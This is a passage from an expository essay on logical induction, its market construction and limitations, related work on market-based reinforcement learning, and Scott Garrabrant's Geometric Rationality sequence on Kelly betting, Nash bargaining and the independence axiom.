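With a budget of 1 dollar and a price of 20 cents, a trader can buy at most 5 shares. Spending the whole dollar is unwise, because if the sentence is still undecided the next day, the rule bars the trader from trading from then on, even if the bet later wins. Suppose it buys 4 shares for 80 cents instead. If a refutation appears, it has 20 cents left to risk. If a proof appears, it has 4.20 dollars and can place much larger orders. While the sentence is undecided, it can risk 4.20 dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true but only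 20 cents in the others.

The second part, the trading firm, combines all the traders into one. It runs a copy of every trader at every whole-dollar budget and weights the copy of trader k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). Trader k joins on day k, so each day's total is a finite calculation. Since a copy can lose at most b dollars, the firm's losses cannot exceed the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b, which is 2 dollars. Any trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a budget above that limit trades exactly as the original does. That copy's gains are unlimited, and the firm receives a fixed fraction of them, so the firm exploits the market too.

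The third part is a market maker, which sees the firm's strategy and looks for prices at which the firm can't profit. Consider a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. For example, if the firm's order for a sentence is 0.3 minus the price, the price settles at 30 cents, where the firm buys nothing. If the order is 1.2 minus the price, the price rises to $1, where the firm buys 0.2 shares but can't profit from them.

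The computer can't always find the exact fixed point, so it tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. These gains add up to less than 1 dollar over all days, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficiently computable trader.

### How this differs from a market of Kelly bettors

Neither the logical induction criterion nor the budgeting step requires traders to follow the Kelly rule. At a price of 20 cents, a Kelly bettor with 1 dollar who believes the probability is 60% stakes half of it. This buys 2.5 shares and leaves the bettor with 3 dollars after a win or 50 cents after a loss. After ten such losses in a row, the bettor still has about a tenth of a cent left to bet. A trader in a logical inductor may stake nearly everything it has, or order one share a day however rich it becomes.

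A trader can also correct the market without estimating the probability that a sentence is true. One of the paper's example traders compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the other.

Wealth also affects prices differently in the two markets. A Kelly bettor's orders grow in proportion to wealth, so the price is a wealth-weighted average of beliefs and wealth changes hands according to Bayes' rule. In a logical inductor, wealth only limits how much a trader can order. A rich trader with small orders has little influence, and its starting weight in the firm never changes. No simple formula describes how prices move from one day to the next. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call the updating mechanism "not very transparent" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shortened version of the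 paper.

The Kelly market guarantees a finite limit on regret after any number of rounds, but only relative to the bettors who are present. Logical induction's guarantees cover every efficiently computable trader, including ones nobody has thought of, but most of them concern what happens as time goes to infinity.

The construction implies a finite limit on each copy's profit. Since the firm gains less than 1 dollar and its other copies together lose at most 2, a copy with weight 1/2^(k+b) gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of 1 dollar, that is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. A Kelly bettor who starts with the same fraction of the market's wealth can beat the market's total log score by at most 70. The two limits measure different things, but the first is far too loose to be useful in practice.

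### What a logical inductor learns

The proofs of most of the paper's theorems show that a simple trader could exploit the prices if they lacked the property in question. For instance, every sentence's price must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents each time while never risking more than 40. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.

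A program that waits for proofs could do that much for provable and refutable sentences, but a logical inductor also learns to predict theorems before their proofs appear. For any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1 as n grows.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input, the statement "the output is 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program. If the nth statement's price on day n kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof, and make a profit each time. The prices must therefore eventually reflect the pattern, even if checking the nth case takes vastly longer than n days. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's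 unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

Another theorem covers statements with no pattern that an efficient method can find. Suppose 7s make up a tenth of some very distant digits of pi, and no efficient rule, even one that uses market prices, can pick out positions where they are more or less common. Then the price of "this digit is a 7" converges to 10 cents, the answer that ordinary probability theory could not give. The price stays near 10 cents until the market can compute the digit.

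The price of a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell toward zero, a trader could buy one share when it dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. The trader would spend at most 1 dollar in total and collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world.

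### What the authors concede

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". One problem is that nobody can compute in advance how long it takes to learn. Suppose a program could give, for every theorem and every margin of error, a date after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is ever outside a margin after the date given for it. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem. Any other sentence has a limiting price below 1, so its price would eventually fail the check. This procedure would decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do.

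The criterion also guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if all its prices were set to zero on day 23, because no trader can make unlimited profits from one bad day. This limitation matters more than slow convergence, because a user needs good probabilities at a particular time.

The algorithm is also extremely inefficient, since it finds prices by brute-force search and checks the firm's gains under every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades. The paper suggests trying a small set of fast traders in a limited field, with approximate prices, but leaves open whether this would work.

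A logical inductor doesn't make decisions. It can't direct its computing time toward one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a provable statement were false. An agent that reasons about its own program may need such answers, because comparing its options means considering actions it provably won't take.

### Later work on markets and computable beliefs

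In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of how bounded inductive agents make decisions. Their agent faces a series of choices and can let the highest-bidding trader make each one. Roughly, the agent must keep testing any efficiently computable strategy whose predicted reward is higher than the agent expects, and must follow the strategies that achieve their predicted reward. A trader that predicts more reward than it achieves loses money, much as a trader in a logical inductor does by buying overpriced shares.

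*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) connects both theories to older work in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. In the paper's simplest design, small programs bid at each step for the right to act. The winner pays the previous winner, acts, collects any reward, and receives the next winner's bid. A program that pays 3, earns a reward of 1 and sells the right for 4 gains 2. No program can bid more than its wealth, so one that keeps overpaying loses influence. Programs enter one at a time with a small allowance, much as traders join the firm in a logical inductor.

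The paper proves that such a market can carry out the same calculation as a standard neural network, but it reports no experiments. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede that trying programs blindly is less efficient than training neural networks with gradients. They also call for theorems, not yet proved, that would extend the guarantees of logical induction and bounded inductive agents to their markets.

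A result from June 2026 helps explain why a logical inductor has to keep revising its prices. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines whether a program could compute one fixed set of coherent probabilities over arithmetic. It starts with a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences. If arithmetic could define these probabilities, "has probability 1" would be such a formula. So arithmetic can't define them, and no program can compute them. The paper then replaces truth with provability, which makes some of the probabilities definable, but still not computable.

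The limiting prices of a logical inductor are also uncomputable. If a program could compute them to within 1/4, it could separate all the provable sentences of arithmetic from all the refutable ones, which a classical theorem rules out. A logical inductor is still possible because its prices must be computable on each day but fully coherent only in the limit.

Logical induction also drops a condition in Gaifman and Snir's framework, under which the probability of "every number has this property" must equal the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers have it. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor's price for "no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction" converges to 1 for each n. Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, and the price of that statement converges to a value below 1.

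## Geometric rationality: Kelly betting as fairness among possible selves

Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a sequence of eight LessWrong posts from November and December, defends Kelly betting without relying on the long run or log utility. It groups Kelly betting with other techniques that tend to maximize a geometric expectation.

Unlike the ordinary expectation, which is a weighted sum, the geometric expectation raises each possible value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

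G = x_1^p_1 × x_2^p_2 × … × x_n^p_n.

The geometric expectation of wealth equals the exponential of its expected logarithm, so the Kelly stake maximizes it. A bettor with $100 who stakes $20 at even odds on heads, which has a 60% chance, ends with either $120 or $80. The ordinary expectation is $104, and the geometric expectation is 120^0.6 × 80^0.4, or about $102. Staking everything raises the ordinary expectation to $120 but lowers the geometric expectation to zero, because one of the factors is zero.

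### One bet, two selves

In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, the second post of the sequence, Garrabrant imagines making this bet once, with his eyes closed. When he opens them, he will see either heads or tails, so his decision affects two possible selves. A dollar is 1.5 times as likely to be useful to the heads-self, so to maximize expected wealth he should stake all 100 dollars on heads, which leaves the tails-self with nothing.

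Garrabrant suggests that, of the 100 dollars, 60 rightfully belong to the heads-self and 40 to the tails-self. Each self bets all its money on its own outcome. The two bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads, which is the Kelly stake. Kelly's analysis allows the same split of the bankroll, but Garrabrant treats each part as belonging to a different self.

The argument depends on who owns what, and fairness alone doesn't settle that. Someone who wanted to help the worse-off self as much as possible would bet nothing and leave both with 100 dollars. Ownership in proportion to probability is a natural rule, but it is an extra assumption.

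The argument also implies, oddly, that people who already have log utility should bet less than Kelly. If each self values money logarithmically, fairness between the selves means maximizing roughly the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth. For someone with 100 dollars, this lowers the stake on the coin from 20 dollars to about 17, with 1 dollar added to wealth in the calculation to avoid infinities. Garrabrant isn't sure he endorses going that far.

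### Marge and her two friends

One attraction of proportional betting is that it doesn't matter where one agent ends and another begins. Suppose Garrabrant has a friend who also has 100 dollars but thinks the same coin has a 90% chance of tails. Garrabrant stakes 20 dollars on heads and the friend stakes 80 on tails, for a net bet of 60 dollars on tails. Marge has 200 dollars and thinks Garrabrant and his friend are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% probability. Her Kelly stake is also 60 dollars on tails.

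If all three staked everything on the side they thought likelier, Garrabrant's and his friend's bets would cancel out, while Marge would put 200 dollars on tails. Under that rule, merging two bettors into one changes how they bet. Garrabrant thinks much of politics is fighting over where to draw such boundaries.

Marge's bet still matches the two friends' combined bet after the coin is tossed. The coin lands heads, leaving Garrabrant with 120 dollars, his friend with 20 and Marge with 140. Garrabrant had given heads six times the probability his friend had, so Marge now trusts him over his friend by 6 to 1. Her probability of heads becomes 37/70, and she stakes 8 dollars on heads. Garrabrant stakes 24 on heads and his friend 16 on tails, which again comes to a net 8 on heads. The bets still match because Kelly betting transfers wealth according to Bayes' rule.

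Abram Demski had earlier noticed a similar pattern in a theorem by Andrew Critch about several parties with different beliefs who share one AI system. If the system's policy cannot be changed to help one party without hurting another, the system acts as if each party had a weight that rises or falls by Bayes' rule as that party's predictions succeed or fail. Demski pointed out that the parties are in effect betting their influence by the Kelly rule.

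He also found this hard to explain as self-interest. A small change in influence usually affects no decisions, but at tipping points it affects a lot, and a selfish party would bet with those points in mind. The Kelly bets make sense as part of a policy that serves the whole group. Demski didn't think it followed that altruists should bet money this way.

### A fee turns the split into a bargain

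So far the odds have been fair. Now suppose a winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If the two selves bet separately, the heads-self ends with 117 dollars and the tails-self with 78. Betting on both sides now wastes money, because a single stake of 20 dollars on heads would leave them with 119 and 80, which gives the selves a gain to divide.

Garrabrant divides it by Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over what each gets without agreement. If some parties count for more than others, each gain carries its owner's weight as an exponent. Here the weights are the probabilities, and without agreement each self gets nothing. With a stake of f dollars on heads, the selves maximize

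(100 + 0.95f)^0.6 × (100 − f)^0.4.

This is the geometric expectation of wealth, so the answer is again the Kelly stake, which is now $17.89. Each self values money linearly, and the logarithm comes only from the bargaining.

With the fee, the friends' combined bet no longer matches Marge's. Garrabrant and his friend would now stake $17.89 on heads and $79.47 on tails, a net $61.58 on tails, whereas Marge would stake $56.32. The bets match again only if the two friends can first bet with each other for free. It is easier to assume free betting between hypotheses in one mind than between separate people.

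Garrabrant also uses divided ownership to explain half Kelly. The bettor manages half of their money according to their own view. For the other half, they accept the market's view and don't bet. Suppose someone with 100 dollars stakes 10 on the coin and wins. The first half is now 60 dollars and the second is still 50. A Bayesian would trust their own view somewhat more after the win, so they would keep this split and stake 12 dollars next time. The half-Kelly bettor divides the money evenly again and stakes 11. Garrabrant sees this as a lasting subsidy to the market's opinion, which he thinks is reasonable for people who don't fully trust their own updating.

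### From selves to people and subagents

Maximizing the same product is also a way to divide resources among people. Suppose two people value money linearly and one gets slightly more utility from each dollar. Giving everything to that person produces the largest total utility, much as staking everything on heads produces the largest expected wealth. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of their utilities instead, which splits the money equally if they have equal weights and would each get nothing without an agreement. It also doesn't require comparing the two people's utilities, since doubling one person's utilities doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged.

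Garrabrant argues that the Nash bargain reconciles two moral ideals. If everyone's utility is rescaled so that the bargain gives each person exactly 1, and the group can randomize, then the bargain maximizes both the average utility, as a utilitarian wants, and the minimum utility, as an egalitarian wants.

The parties can also be parts of one agent. Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which of several options is best, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. If there is a 70% chance that the left of two slot machines pays more, it plays the left machine with probability 0.7. Two advocates within the agent, each wanting its own machine played as often as possible, reach the same result if their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. They maximize a^0.7 × (1 − a)^0.3, where a is the chance of playing the left machine, which gives a = 0.7. With money, the agent can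 divide its stake between the options, so it doesn't need to randomize.

Garrabrant keeps ordinary expected utility within each party. He warns that if the parties are too small, an agent may choose actions in proportion to their value and never maximize anything.

### Alice and Bob's move

Garrabrant's use of both kinds of average conflicts with standard decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Garrabrant rejects one of those axioms, independence, under which mixing the same third prospect into two options must not reverse the preference between them.

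His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
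| Bob | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

If California isn't possible, the couple chooses Boston, where the product of their utilities is 0.6, compared with 0.2 in Atlanta. Suppose instead that they must plan before hearing about the job, and they will go to California if the offer comes. With Boston as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.6 and Bob's is 2.6, for a product of 1.56. With Atlanta, the figures are 0.68 and 2.44, for a product of 1.66. The chance of going to California reverses their preference between Boston and Atlanta. Bob already does well in most of the possible worlds, so the couple chooses Atlanta, which Alice prefers, in the rest.

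A couple that maximized a weighted sum of their utilities could not do this. Choosing Atlanta over Boston gives Alice 0.4 more utility and Bob 0.8 less, and the chance of California shrinks both differences by the same proportion.

Garrabrant conceded in a comment that Kelly betting alone doesn't break the axiom, since a Kelly bettor maximizes expected log wealth. The conflict appears only when an agent takes an ordinary expectation within each party and a geometric one across them. The geometric expectation therefore justifies Kelly's rule in a new way but doesn't change how a Kelly bettor behaves. The critique *Total utilitarianism is fine* argues that the whole approach is mostly a change of notation. It also argues that people who really have linear utility would rather gamble than take a guaranteed equal share, so a theory that imposes the equal share overrides their wishes. The same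 objection applies to Garrabrant's two selves. In standard theory, having linear utility means wanting to stake everything on heads, so his argument needs a sense in which each self can value money linearly without that settling how the person should gamble.

### Could someone exploit the couple?

The usual defense of the axiom is that people who break it are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on Atlanta as their fallback and the job offer doesn't come. A trader might now charge them a penny to switch to Boston, which they would prefer if California had never been possible. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they chose a policy for all the possible worlds and still count Bob's happiness in the worlds where he got the job, which decision theorists call being updateless.

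A standard thought experiment makes updatelessness more plausible. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you 250 dollars, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth 75 dollars on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you 100 dollars. People who want the benefit of the policy have to keep caring about the heads world after learning that they aren't in it. *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent LessWrong post by Ihor Kendiukhov, quotes Garrabrant's view that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake" because the arguments for it assume people stop caring about such worlds.

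But the thought experiment only partly supports his conclusion. An agent can pick the policy with the highest expected utility, pay on tails, and still satisfy the independence axiom when comparing whole policies. Updatelessness therefore allows the couple's behavior but doesn't require it.

Kendiukhov's main contribution is to spell out what the money-pump argument assumes. In 1988 Peter Hammond derived the independence axiom from two conditions: people carry out their plans, and at each point they consider only what can still happen. Kendiukhov keeps the first condition and drops the second. Edward McClennen had defended this position in 1990 as "resolute choice", which means choosing the best overall plan and then following it.

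In a sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, Kendiukhov describes the protection this gives an agent that foresees every offer, never ranks a plan above one that does better in every possible state, and sticks to the best plan. Such an agent can't end up worse off in every state than if it had refused all the offers, because refusing them was one of the plans it considered. The guarantee doesn't cover unexpected offers.

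Elliott Thornley objected in the comments, drawing on the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, that a resolute person who reaches the moment of choice must either act against their preferences, which looks irrational, or change them, which doesn't defend the original preferences. Kendiukhov answered that the agent's preferences were always about the whole course of events, so they neither change nor conflict with the plan. Garrabrant could say the same of Alice and Bob, but Bob still has to spend his life in a city he rates at 0.2 because of a job he didn't get. Garrabrant even applies the reasoning to a couple who never discussed a fallback, arguing that they should do what they would have agreed to do. It is unclear how far back into their lost opportunities such a couple should look.

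Kendiukhov also claims support from ergodicity economics, Ole Peters's program of maximizing growth over time, but this argument is weaker. As another commenter noted, an agent who maximizes expected log wealth satisfies the independence axiom. The sequel acknowledges that maximizing growth coincides with maximizing expected utility in any fixed environment. The two conflict only when the agent changes its rule between environments, for instance when it moves from an environment where bets multiply wealth to one where they add to it.

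Many people who violate the axioms of choice under risk do so on purpose. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) asked subjects about both axioms and gambles, then let them revise answers that conflicted. Among the patterns that could be clearly interpreted, about 70% of violations were intentional and 30% mistakes. This is evidence against the view that violations are mainly due to confusion, though people can be deliberately wrong.

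### Groups, side payments and richer outcomes

Some of Garrabrant's readers appealed to a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* summarizes it as saying that if a group's utility function ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every member does, it must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. These readers argued that multiplying utilities may be a useful procedure but doesn't describe a group's preferences. However, the theorem assumes that the group has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and so already satisfies the independence axiom. It shows what Garrabrant gives up, but not that he is wrong to give it up. He asked one critic why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't.

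Side payments raise a more practical objection. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing a pile of tokens that are worth far more to Bob. Suppose there are 100 tokens, each worth 1 cent to Alice and 10 million dollars to Bob. Nash bargaining over the tokens alone gives each person 50, worth 50 cents to Alice and 500 million dollars to Bob. If Bob can pay Alice, he should take all the tokens and give her half the money, which leaves each of them with 500 million dollars. When people can freely transfer something they both value linearly, Nash bargaining amounts to maximizing the total and splitting the surplus.

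Garrabrant agreed that a couple who could compensate each other at a fixed rate should maximize the sum, but he had deliberately picked a decision too big for such compensation. Possible selves can't pay each other after the toss, but the bet moves money between them beforehand. At even odds, the two selves' final amounts always add up to 200 dollars, and the Kelly stake divides this total 60 to 40.

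Another objection is that the independence axiom can be kept if the outcomes are redescribed. "Atlanta after the job fell through" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" could count as different outcomes, each with its own utility. The couple's choices would then fit expected utility. Kendiukhov replies that if any detail can go into the description, no behavior could violate the axiom, so it gives no guidance on how to choose.

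For Alice and Bob, the new description of the outcome would also have to include how likely the offer had been, which is an unusual detail. Recording only that the offer fell through isn't enough because, with the utilities in the table, they prefer Boston as the fallback if the chance of the offer is below 10%, Atlanta if it is above 50%, and a random choice in between.

### The choice of zero

The most serious gap, which Garrabrant points out himself, is that multiplying utilities requires a zero point for each party, and expected utility theory doesn't supply one. Adding 2 to each of Bob's utilities doesn't affect his own choices, but it changes where the couple moves. Without California, Atlanta now beats Boston by 2.2 to 1.8.

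The problem of choosing a zero can arise even with money, which seems to have a natural one. In the bet with the 5% fee, Garrabrant assumed that the selves get nothing if they fail to agree. They could instead bet separately and end with $117 and $78. If the bargain starts from those amounts, the best stake is $20.36, which is more than the Kelly stake of $17.89 and even more than the $20 they would stake without a fee. So Nash bargaining among possible selves produces the Kelly rule only if every self gets nothing when they disagree.

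Fallbacks also weaken the claim that boundaries between groups don't matter. If everyone's fallback is worth zero, two groups bargaining as blocs maximize the same product as their members would in a single negotiation. But if each group could do reasonably well on its own, the blocs subtract those fallbacks from their group products before multiplying, and the result can differ from the members' joint bargain.

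When a reader praised the sequence's "solid theoretical grounding", Garrabrant replied that he didn't think it had much. He had delayed publishing, hoping to develop some, but posted what he had after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and people in his community were looking for guidance. In the last post, he describes the sequence as a reaction to a flawed theory and a suggestion of where a better one might develop. In April 2023 he posted a mathematical question about weaker versions of the independence axiom, which he was exploring as possible replacements.
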